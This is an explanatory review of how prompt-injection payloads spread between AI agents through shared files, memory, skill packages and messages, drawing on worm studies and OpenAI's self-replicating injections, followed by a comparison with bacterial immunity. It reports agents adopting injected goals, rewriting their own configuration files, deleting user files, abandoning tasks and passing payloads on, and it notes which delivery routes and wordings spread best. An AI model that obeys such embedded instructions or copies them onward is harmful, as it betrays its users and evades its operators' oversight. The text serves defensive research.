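# Immunity against horizontally transferred code in AI agent populations

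## What is horizontally transferred code, and what would immunity to it mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, files and often a memory, so it can act as well as answer. Agents increasingly read what other agents have written, and some of it changes how they behave afterwards. Horizontally transferred code means text, program files or model weights that pass between agents which are not copies of one another and that change the recipient's behaviour. The part that causes the change is called the payload. Some payloads also make the recipient pass them on, so they can spread through a population of agents like an infectious disease or, more closely, like the loose pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria.

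*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation study of workplace and household assistants, gives an example. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report. An attacker has inserted a passage into the report that tells assistants to remember a certain goal and include it in whatever they write. The assistant writes the summary and also saves a note in its private memory. When Alice later asks for a handoff document, the assistant works from its memory and writes both the goal and the instruction to spread it into the new file. Bob's assistant reads that file and saves its own note. The two assistants never exchange a message, and the attacker never has access to Bob's assistant. The payload spreads because Alice and Bob share files for ordinary reasons. In the study's main experiments, infected assistants also sent each new document through an outside service that restored a clean copy of the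 payload. Without that service, assistants paraphrase the payload and drop parts of it, so it degrades with each copy.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model can take into account only the text it is currently given, its context window, and it retains nothing between sessions. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that security analysis has to treat model and harness as one unit. A hostile rule may do nothing in an agent that has no authority to act, while even a modestly susceptible model can do serious damage if its harness grants too many permissions.

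At the start of a session, the harness fills the top of the context window with the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank anything a user types. In many harnesses, part of it comes from plain text files that the agent can edit. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) studied two such systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which automatically load files named CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, respectively. Other files enter the context only if the agent follows a pointer and opens them. OpenClaw, a popular harness for personal assistants, has a file called SOUL.md for the agent's character and goals and another called MEMORY.md for what it has learned. An agent's persistent memory consists of the files or stores it writes in one session and reads in later ones.

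Two further carriers, skill packages and adapters, come from outside. A skill package is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that equips an agent for a task. Users download them from public registries. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator adds to a base model to change its behaviour. Of all these carriers, text spreads most easily because any agent that reads can take it in. An adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for, and it does nothing until an operator installs it.

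### Why text can act as code

For a language model, a paragraph of English is almost literally code. Conventional software has a workable boundary between the program and the material it processes, and where that boundary was missing, engineers could add one. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. This stopped working when AT&T moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an entry typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers now prevent it with queries that fix in advance which parts are commands.

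Language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach it as one stream. A prompt injection is text, in material an agent reads, that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

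Model makers try to draw the line by training instead. The harness wraps each stretch of text in tags that mark its role (user message, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on), and the maker trains the model to give the roles different authority. A web page arrives as tool output, which the agent should treat as information and never as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models use the tags to tell roles apart. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each role tag in turn and trained a simple classifier, a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a token. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. In a short, correctly tagged conversation about gardening, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability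 of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, so the style of the text had overridden the label. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probe measured the least to 70% where it measured the most.

Models do not obey everything they read. In one of the experiments by Ye and colleagues, plain injections hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to get an agent to overwrite its own memory files using outside text, although a payload already in those files could steer the current session and later ones. The same hostile prompt may also fail on one reading and succeed on the next, whereas an SQL injection gives the same result every time. *The Promptware Kill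 Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the differences from older attacks.

*ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture meant to restore the missing boundary between instructions and data. The network rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so the model represents the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Scepticism about a complete fix is still common. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never go away entirely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

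Memory adds a difficulty that separating instructions from data at input would not remove by itself. *MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent may store an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it in a later session, when the original document is no longer present. By then the instruction looks like the agent's own note. Separation depends on labeling each piece of text correctly, and the label marking this text as an outsider's was lost when the agent wrote the note.

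### Vertical and horizontal transfer

When a bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit its chromosome. Biologists call this vertical transfer. Many bacteria also carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome. A plasmid can often pass from one living cell to a neighbour, sometimes of another species, and this is called horizontal transfer. Plasmids are frequently useful to their hosts (many genes for antibiotic resistance travel this way), but copying and expressing the extra DNA uses some of the cell's energy and materials.

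Code can spread among agents by both routes. If an operator clones an agent together with its files, every clone starts with whatever those files contain, which is vertical transfer. An agent can also pass a payload to its own continuation. When a context window fills up, the harness prompts the model for a summary and continues from it. In 2026, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted an OpenAI report of models in training that had subverted themselves through these summaries. Transfer from Alice's assistant to Bob's is horizontal, and so is transfer through a configuration file that a user copies from a public repository, since the user's agent takes on every instruction in it. Much of this horizontal transfer is wanted, because agents benefit from each other's work through shared skills and notes.

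The comparison with plasmids is imperfect because enzymes copy a plasmid letter by letter, whereas an agent tends to reword what it passes on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideological payloads along chains of up to ten agents. Some payloads lost their original content along the way, but the agents kept passing something on. For instance, a payload about the rights of AI systems ended as a custom of acknowledging the next agent in the chain. Conversely, assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to spread it. A payload therefore has a part that gets it copied and a part that does something else to the host, and either can be lost without the other.

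Horizontal transfer matters because it lets a payload spread even when the agents carrying it do badly. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, and 100 of them carry a payload that makes them slow and unreliable. Every week the staff replace a fifth of the carriers with clean agents. After one week 80 carriers remain, and after ten weeks about 11. Now suppose each carrier also passes the payload to one other agent every two weeks on average, while the payload's harm and the replacement rate stay the same. In the first week the 100 carriers infect 50 more, the staff replace a fifth of the 150, and 120 remain. After ten weeks there are about 619. The number of carriers would hold steady if each passed the payload on once every four weeks, because 100 carriers would become 125 each week and replacement would bring them back to 100.

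Harm can still limit a payload's spread by making the next agent less likely to take it up, an effect the arithmetic above does not include. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful payloads spread less well than benign ones, and that some models did not take up the overtly harmful ones at all.

### Four steps of transmission

For Bob's assistant to become a new source of infection, four things must happen. A file with the payload must enter its context window (exposure). The assistant must treat the payload as something to act on or believe (adoption). The payload must outlast the session, usually in memory or in an instruction file (persistence). The assistant must later put a working copy where another agent will read it (onward copying). A hop is one completed passage of the payload from an infected agent to another.

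Exposure depends mostly on people and workflows (who shares which files with whom) and hardly at all on the model. The confusion of roles causes its harm at adoption. Persistence depends on both the harness and the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped the context of every agent in their chains between sessions, so a payload could survive only in files. Gemini 3 Flash often overwrote its SOUL.md with the payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often, and the payloads that lasted in it survived through additional files.

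Researchers use different criteria for counting an agent as infected. *AgentWorm* (2026) counts an agent only if the payload is in its core configuration file, runs at every start-up, and spreads to other agents without further help from the attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* separately counts assistants that remember the attacker's goal and those that also retain enough of the mechanism to spread it. These differences make infection rates hard to compare across studies.

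A self-propagating prompt, meaning a prompt injection that also causes the agent to pass it on, can sometimes spread without being stored in the agent's memory. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a harmless example that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had to answer an email containing a request that any automated reader reply in Spanish and paste the whole message into the reply. The agent did both, so its reply carried the same request to whoever received it. Because the request persists in the email, the chain would continue even if the agent forgot everything a second later.

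Brodt and colleagues divide attacks in this family into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the attacker's objective. Initial access covers exposure, and privilege escalation (bypassing the model's safety training) is one way to achieve adoption. Persistence means the same in both schemes, and lateral movement corresponds to onward copying. Reconnaissance, command and control, and actions on the objective concern what the attacker gets out of a compromised agent. They determine the damage, but a payload can spread without them.

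### Immune agents and protected populations

Immunity to horizontally transferred code means a lower probability of any of the four steps. It can be partial, and an agent can have it without recognising the payload. A harness that never lets outside text into memory gives some immunity, and so does a model that ignores commands in documents. Because a hop requires every step, the probabilities multiply. If an exposed agent adopts a payload half the time, keeps it half the time and later copies it half the time, one exposure in eight produces a new source. Halving any one of those probabilities makes it one in sixteen.

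Whether a population is safe is a separate matter, usually measured by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. Each generation of infections is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1. R0 is the value of R when no agent is defended or yet infected. In the company with 100,000 agents, a newly infected agent goes through an average of four weekly rounds of transmission before the staff retire it, and it infects an average of half an agent per round, so R0 is 2. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the same idea. If a meeting between two agents transmits the payload one time in ten, the payload tends to spread once infected agents meet more than ten others.

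Suppose the company now installs a filter on every agent that stops six transmissions out of ten. R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, although each agent would still catch the payload from four transmissions in ten. If the company instead makes a single agent perfectly immune, that agent is safe, but R stays at practically 2 for the others. Averages within one group can also mislead. Matsuoka gives an example, with assumed numbers, in which neither of two classes of agents could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections passing back and forth between them raise the combined R to 1.09.

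Documents can also carry the code, and unlike agents, they are not retired. Resetting an infected assistant's memory cures it, but the files it has already written stay in circulation and can infect it again. In the largest simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the harness screened neither memory nor outgoing files, each agent infected early on passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others.

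## How far does such code spread among undefended agents?

Researchers have been building self-propagating prompts since 2024. That year Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, named after a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that disrupted the early internet in 1988. Morris II spread among email assistants that stored all incoming mail and looked up old messages when drafting new ones. The assistants saved a hostile message automatically and later copied it into a reply. Prompt Infection, which Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published the same year, spread through the messages that agents in a team send each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that where agents share a store of text, the storage system does the copying, so a payload can spread without an agent choosing to copy it. The experiments of 2026 are a harder test for a payload because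 their agents choose what to save and pass on.

These experiments are the baseline for judging defenses. Here, "undefended" means that the harness runs with its usual settings and does not screen memory, files or messages. The models still have whatever resistance their makers trained into them. In some of the same studies, a sandbox or a short written warning stopped the payloads, so the figures below describe default setups rather than the best available ones.

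### Infecting one agent

AgentWorm, which its developers first called ClawWorm, is a worm for agents that run in OpenClaw. The developers ran several agents on one machine, gave each its own files, and connected them only through simulated chat channels. The payload could reach an agent through a web page, a skill package, or a direct message from an infected agent. Its action was to collect information about the host machine, waste the machine's computing power, or fetch further orders from the attacker. The developers tried each of the nine combinations of route and action 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. An infected agent had up to eight turns of conversation to get its target to comply, and it could start over twice.

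In the developers' trials, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, meaning that the target stored the payload in its configuration file, ran it after a restart and passed it on. A target counted as passing it on if it included the payload in a reply to a routine message in a new channel, so the figure does not account for whether a third agent would then catch it. Skill packages worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Repeated attempts helped a great deal with some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, for which the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three. In 90 further trials, no agent had removed the payload from its configuration file after five restarts.

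Some agents passed the payload on without running its harmful part. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the payload into its configuration in 65% of trials, ran it in 48% and spread it in 55%. AgentWorm's developers call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and an operator who looks only for damage would miss them. The developers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, another organisation's harness, which has more built-in checks. It succeeded there in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw by the same route and with the same model.

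### How many hops a payload survives

An outbreak requires newly infected agents to be about as infectious as the first one. AgentWorm's developers started 90 chains of up to five hops, using Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of their models. The chains averaged 4.8 hops when the payload travelled in a skill package, 4.1 when it travelled as a link to a web page, and 3.0 when each agent had to write it out in a message. A package or link delivers the same text every time, but the wording of the messages weakened from one agent to the next. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the configuration file became vaguer. As a result, the average success rate per hop was 74% for messages, compared with 96% for packages.

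Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the same problem in longer chains. They connected an infected agent with a fresh one, let the two exchange messages for ten turns each, wiped both contexts, and then connected the newly infected agent with another fresh one. Some of their payloads carried an ideology. They had first developed these in teams of coding agents by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful versions. These payloads worked poorly in the chains. Of six ideologies, two failed to infect even the first fresh agent and one stopped spreading after a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but the agents that carried them showed little of the ideology when questioned.

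Besides rewording the content, agents blended it with the character description in their SOUL.md. A payload about American dominance began as a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology. Some hops later, agents were telling each other that they depended on Linux and a common type of processor. The infection rate did not fall as the ideology faded. When the researchers bred new payloads in the chains, some kept both their content and their infectiousness over many hops. The successful ones tended to include instructions to copy them word for word.

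Payloads that carried an action spread more steadily than those that carried an ideology. The researchers tested four: one left a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, one secretly added a label to code files, one deleted a user's files, and one ran an installation script from an unknown source. The first agent, which the researchers had infected by hand, passed its payload on in 61% of meetings. Agents infected later did so about half the time, and this rate stayed roughly level along the chain. By the researchers' rule of thumb, such a payload would keep spreading if each infected agent met more than two others.

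In both of these studies the agents talk to each other directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* removed that channel. Its 36 simulated workflows cover customer support, software engineering, healthcare operations, household matters, social gatherings and personal planning. Each workflow involves 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant running in OpenClaw that reads, writes or edits a file only when its user asks. Each run starts with one infected file. The researchers tuned the wording of the attack for each of four models on other workflows, then kept it fixed. They ran every workflow twice per model. The attacker's goals ranged from instilling a preference for a brand of cola to getting the attacker's software run.

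| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Assistants reached in the 30-agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

Many chains ended only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain that had reached a given hop had a 98% chance of reaching the next for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 84% for Kimi-K2.6 and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 71%, about half of the surviving chains die out every two hops.

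All of these figures come from the version of the attack that uses an outside service to restore the payload. The assistant still has to remember the goal and the instruction to use the service, but it doesn't have to reproduce the full text. The researchers also tested a version without the service on a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 workflows. One infected file gave 21% of assistants both the goal and working instructions for spreading it, compared with 32% to 73% by the same strict count for the four models in the main experiments. Without the service, only 38% of runs infected a first assistant, 30% reached a second hop, 12% a third and 5% a fourth.

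The difference is not a clean measure of what the service contributes, because the model was also different and the researchers spent less effort tuning the attack. The decline is easier to explain, because assistants that had the payload in memory left it out of many of the files they wrote. The payload was irrelevant to the task of writing a handoff document, and 32% of the files lacked it at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. Most of the surviving copies kept the instruction to spread word for word. Omission therefore did more than rewording to stop this payload, whereas rewording was the main problem for AgentWorm's messages.

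### How much of a population it reaches

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave teams of six coding agents a shared workspace, a queue of programming tasks and 30 turns per agent. They put an ideology into the system prompt of one agent, which could only send messages. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology at the end. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a payload about whale welfare led much of the team to design software to translate whale calls. In another, with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that came to believe in AI supremacy dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and edited start-up files so that the message would survive. More serious steps were rare, and agents probed the server they were running on in only one of 20 such trials.

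The first agent caused much of this spread, since it could keep messaging everyone. When the researchers let it message only one other agent, which would then have to convert the rest, few agents adopted the ideology. A high infection rate in a small, fully connected team is therefore weak evidence about R, because the newly infected agents may be contributing almost nothing to the spread.

The larger runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus* trace who infected whom. In each, thirty people and their assistants work through about 190 tasks, starting with three infected files in circulation. The researchers ran three such workflows on each of the four models. The payload reached most assistants in every run, and the longest chain of infection had eight hops. The number of infected assistants grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, rather than exponentially. The pace depended on file sharing,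 because an assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the payload's goal (in the smaller workflows, with a probability of 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna and up to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected.

Transmission was very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the fifth that spread the code most caused 69% of all transmissions. In one run, a single file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 infections.

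The early reproduction number was 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 for both GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6. It fell below 1 later in the runs as uninfected assistants became scarce. These are rough estimates based on 19 to 30 early infections per model, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the value for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers designed the large workflows so that an outbreak would neither die out nor take over trivially, and they gave every assistant at least two independent files through which the payload could reach it. The values above 1 therefore show that ordinary file sharing can sustain an outbreak, but they don't estimate the reproduction number in an average office.

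AgentWorm's developers projected a much larger outbreak, among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that every agent meets five others per round and multiplied this by the success rates from their trials, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per round. In their projection, 95% to 97% of the population ends up infected even if operators clean 5% of the infected agents every round. The result depends heavily on the five contacts, which the developers did not measure. The per-round infection figures are also not comparable with the values from the file-sharing runs, which cover everything an infected assistant does until the run ends.

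### Differences between models and payloads

The choice of model affects the success rate about as much as any other factor in these experiments. In AgentWorm's trials, the success rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. A model that resisted payloads delivered one way could still be vulnerable to those delivered another way. GLM-5 stopped most of the payloads that came by web page or direct message, but 90% of those in skill packages succeeded.

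Newer and more capable models are often harder to infect, with clear exceptions. In the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers placed the payload in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But in the coding teams, both GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 were immune to the ideology of AI supremacy, which infected Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B.

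Such rankings partly reflect how hard the attackers tried. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their payloads on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which gives other models an advantage. This doesn't fully explain Sonnet 4.6's resistance, because breeding payloads directly against it also failed. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for a working attack took far longer for GPT-5.6 Luna than for the other three models, but it eventually succeeded. The researchers did not run the full experiment on the strongest assistants available.

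Harmful payloads generally spread less well. For the file-sharing workflows, the researchers repeated the main experiment with only security-critical goals, such as disabling an alarm or installing a secret login key. The share of assistants that stored the goal fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 47% to 32% for Kimi-K2.6. The share fell less for the two more susceptible models (from 85% to 83% and from 98% to 91%), but their chains also became shorter. With GPT-OSS-120B, 19% of runs reached a fourth hop, compared with 61% in the main experiment.

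Whether a payload spreads seems to depend more on how harmful it looks than on how harmful it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues never got an openly misaligned ideology to spread among Haiku 4.5 agents, yet the same model passed on a payload that deleted files and presented the deletion as routine tidying. A payload for stealing passwords and other secrets failed on Haiku 4.5 despite several attempts but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. In AgentWorm's trials, success rates ranged only from 57% to 69% across the three payload actions and varied more by route of infection.

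### From the laboratory to the wild

OpenAI has found self-replicating injections in its own training environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the disclosure to 25 September 2026 and reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that the injections turned up in June during adversarial training of GPT-5.6, in which a model learns to resist attacks by practising on them. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trains to find new prompt injections.

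The email that asked for a reply in Spanish was the simplest case. In a second case, a user asked for a spreadsheet made from a set of data, and a fake system warning hidden in the data got the agent to delete its report and copy the whole attack into a file. In a third, a trail of Slack messages led the agent away from its task until it forwarded the injected message. OpenAI calls this attack multi-hop, but the hops are between successive messages that one agent reads, not between agents. The vulnerable model was GPT-5.4-mini in the first two cases and GPT-5.5 in the third.

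*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes these injections as having emerged during training, but according to CBINEWS, OpenAI had added an explicit objective that the injection make the model repeat it in an output channel others could read. The finding is therefore good evidence that an automated search can produce self-copying text that works on recent models, but weak evidence that such text appears unprompted. In each of the three cases, the account ends with one agent making a copy and doesn't show a second agent taking it up.

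The best evidence about spread in the wild comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active members at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and discarded about half, which belonged to a spam campaign for a digital token. They searched the rest for keywords related to self-propagation, which left about 35,000 posts. A language model classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts at something like a self-propagating prompt. The researchers then looked for copies by checking for shared links and names, repeated ten-word strings, and similar meaning.

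Some clusters of similar posts looked like outbreaks, but one account or a handful of accounts had written nearly everything in each. The most prominent attempt was a request that agents post in a certain forum, repeat the request in full in every future post, and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts posting at the same regular rate produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, so the request spread one hop, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, but it was also popular with people on the wider internet, so human owners may have helped spread it.

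Attempts are evidently common. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. The search found no second hops, but it covered only public posts and started from explicit phrases about spreading, so it could have missed a payload that moved through private memory or used subtler wording. An outbreak as large as those in the laboratory runs would still have been hard to overlook.

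Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to start an outbreak on a private imitation of Moltbook, but the breeding method that had worked in the chains failed there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the payload. Even when one agent was infected, its reposts were too weak to infect the next. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware, a script that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md when the agent ran it.

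Laboratory conditions favour the payload in several ways. The agents in the chains mostly had nothing else to do, and when the researchers gave them programming tasks, infected agents often did the work without passing anything on. In the file-sharing workflows, all the assistants in a run used the same model and the attack was tuned to it, whereas a real office may use a mixture of models. The experiments also lacked people who might intervene. AgentWorm's developers expect slower spread on real channels, partly because someone may notice an odd request to change a configuration file and step in.

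Attackers may also have had little reason to make their code self-propagating. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that automated accounts on an open network such as Moltbook can reach every reader without help from infected agents. In a coding team whose members share one machine, a single compromised agent gives an attacker access to that machine. Self-propagation becomes worthwhile when the agent with the valuable permissions is several hops away from anything an outsider can access. The researchers expect companies to build more such systems as they give agents specialised roles.

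The largest unknown is how often agents meet. R depends on the number of contacts and the chance of transmission at each one, but the laboratory studies measured only the chance of transmission. Their designs fixed the contacts as five peers per round, a new partner after every wipe, or a schedule of shared files, whereas nobody set the contacts on Moltbook.

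## How do bacteria keep out foreign DNA, and what carries over to software?

A bacterium's machinery reads foreign DNA in the same way as its own because nearly all organisms share one genetic code. AI agents are exposed to hostile text by a similar weakness, since a language model receives its instructions and a stranger's words as one stream. Plasmids carry foreign DNA between neighbouring cells, some bacteria take up loose DNA from their surroundings, and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, inject theirs. An infected cell typically makes dozens of new phages, then bursts and releases them among its neighbours.

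Most bacteria have specialized defenses against foreign DNA, whereas an agent in a default setup has only its model's training to protect it. No bacterial defense keeps out everything, and a perfect barrier would also keep out useful genes. Parts of these defenses depend on the chemistry of DNA, but the principles behind them could also apply to text, files and adapters.

### Marking the cell's own DNA

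Phages that grow well in one strain of bacteria often fail in another because the second strain has a restriction-modification system, which marks the cell's own DNA and cuts DNA lacking the mark. Arber and other researchers worked this out in the 1960s, as he recounts in *Horizontal Gene Transfer among Bacteria and Its Role in Biological Evolution* (2014).

The most common type consists of two enzymes that bind to the same short sequence of DNA letters, called the recognition site, which is usually four to six letters long (GAATTC, for example). One enzyme attaches a small chemical tag, a methyl group, to the site wherever it occurs in the cell's DNA. The other cuts DNA at the same site, but only if the tag is missing. In a random sequence, a given six-letter site occurs about once every 4,096 letters, so the enzyme could cut a phage's 40,000-letter DNA in about ten places, even if the cell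 had never encountered that phage before.

The system also has to spare the cell's DNA while the cell is copying it. DNA has two strands, and each new copy has an old strand with tags and a new strand without them. A tag on one strand is enough to prevent cutting (Kirillov, Morozova and colleagues, 2022, *Cells with stochastically increased methyltransferase to restriction endonuclease ratio provide an entry*). This gives the marking enzyme time to tag the new strand.

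The tag does not alter the genetic information. It shows only that the DNA has been in a cell with this marking enzyme, so the cell will cut a useful plasmid that lacks the tag and spare a deadly phage that has it. Arber concludes that these systems drastically limit horizontal transfer among bacteria but let a little foreign DNA through.

### How an invader acquires the mark

When unmarked DNA enters the cell, both enzymes compete for its recognition sites. The cutting enzyme usually wins, and a single cut can stop the infection. But if the marking enzyme reaches every site first, the foreign DNA looks like the cell's own.

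*Molecular noise of innate immunity shapes bacteria-phage ecologies* gives the probability that a phage escapes as (m/(r + m))^N, where m is the marking enzyme's rate, r is the cutting enzyme's rate, and N is the number of identical, independent sites on the phage. If the cutting enzyme is nine times as fast as the marking enzyme, the phage has a one-in-ten chance of getting through at each site. With four sites, it escapes one time in 10,000.

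Suppose a million such phages attack a colony. About 100 survive, and each multiplies inside a cell whose marking enzyme tags the new phage DNA along with the cell's own. If each infected cell releases 50 phages, the 100 survivors produce 5,000 marked phages, and these produce 250,000 in the next round. Every other cell of the same type treats the marked phage DNA as its own, so the defense no longer stops any of these phages.

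The outcome therefore depends heavily on the size of the attack. With 1,000 phages instead of a million, there is a 90% chance that none escapes and the infection ends. Gurney, Pleška and Levin (2019), in *Why put up with immunity when there is resistance*, simulated an intermediate case in which about one escape was expected on average. In about half the runs, no phage escaped and the bacteria cleared the infection. In most of the others, marked phages spread until the population was taken over by mutant bacteria whose surface the phages could not attach to. The researchers put real escape rates between one in 100 and one in 100 million, depending on the system and the phage.

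To find out which cells let the phages in, Kirillov and colleagues measured the amounts of the two enzymes in individual cells of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, by attaching a fluorescent protein of a different colour to each enzyme. These amounts vary by chance, and phages multiplied mainly in cells with a lot of marking enzyme relative to cutting enzyme. A few such cells can therefore cause a colony to lose its protection, even if the average cell is well defended.

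A phage can also lose the mark. If it infects a cell that has no such system, its offspring are unmarked, and protected cells can cut their DNA again. *BREX system of Escherichia coli distinguishes self from non-self by methylation* documents this for BREX, another defense based on marking. Phages from protected cells had the mark at all 18 of their recognition sites and infected other protected cells well. After one round of growth in unprotected cells, their offspring could no longer infect protected cells efficiently.

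### Storing pieces of past invaders

CRISPR stores short pieces of past invaders' DNA and cuts whatever matches them, rather than marking the cell's own DNA. The pieces are kept in an array, a stretch of the chromosome in which one short sequence repeats many times, with a different piece, called a spacer, between each pair of repeats. Each spacer is 23 to 55 letters long, according to Gurney and colleagues.

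*CRISPR Provides Acquired Resistance Against Viruses in Prokaryotes* (Barrangou et al., 2007) showed that spacers give bacteria resistance to phages. After exposing bacteria to phages, the researchers found new spacers in the array that came from the phages' DNA. When they added or removed particular spacers, the bacteria's resistance changed. How well a spacer protected against a phage depended on how closely their sequences matched.

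*Function and Regulation of Clustered Regularly Interspaced Short Palindromic Repeats (CRISPR)* (Richter, Chang and Fineran, 2012) describes how the system works. Enzymes first insert a short piece of the invader's DNA into the array as a spacer. The cell then copies the array into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and cuts the copy into guide RNAs that each contain one spacer. A guide RNA joins a group of Cas proteins. If DNA matching the spacer enters later, the guide RNA pairs with it and a Cas enzyme cuts it.

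A cell must survive an infection to benefit from the spacer it acquires, and most phages kill quickly. Gurney and colleagues think that cells probably acquire their spacers from defective phages that cannot multiply. Even then, acquisition is rare. In their simulations, they assumed that a cell acquires a spacer in between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 infections.

The same defense works against plasmids. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer studied a hospital strain of the skin bacterium *Staphylococcus epidermidis*. One of its spacers matches a gene in nearly all known plasmids that pass between staphylococci, including some that carry antibiotic resistance. A plasmid with this gene could not get into the strain. The researchers then changed nine letters of the gene without changing its protein. The reworded gene no longer matched the spacer, and the plasmid, which still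 worked as before, entered as easily as it entered a strain without CRISPR. The original plasmid also got in when they deleted the array.

Every guide RNA also matches the spacer it came from, so the system needs a way to avoid cutting its own array. In many bacteria, the Cas enzyme cuts only if a specific short motif lies next to the matching sequence. Koonin and Zhang explain in *Coupling immunity and programmed cell suicide in prokaryotes* that the array lacks this motif. *S. epidermidis* uses a different method, as Marraffini and Sontheimer found in *Self versus non-self discrimination during CRISPR RNA-directed immunity*. Its guide RNAs include a few letters from the neighbouring repeat. These letters pair with the repeat in the array, which prevents cutting, but they usually have nothing to pair with in a plasmid. When the researchers put the repeat's letters beside the target in a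 plasmid, CRISPR no longer attacked the plasmid, and when they altered the repeat beside a spacer, the system attacked its own array.

Daughter cells inherit the array because it is part of the chromosome, and a bacterium's descendants can keep a spacer for very many generations. Koonin and Zhang call CRISPR the only known immune system that acquires immunity to particular invaders and records it in the genome. A person who recovers from measles, for example, does not pass the antibodies on genetically.

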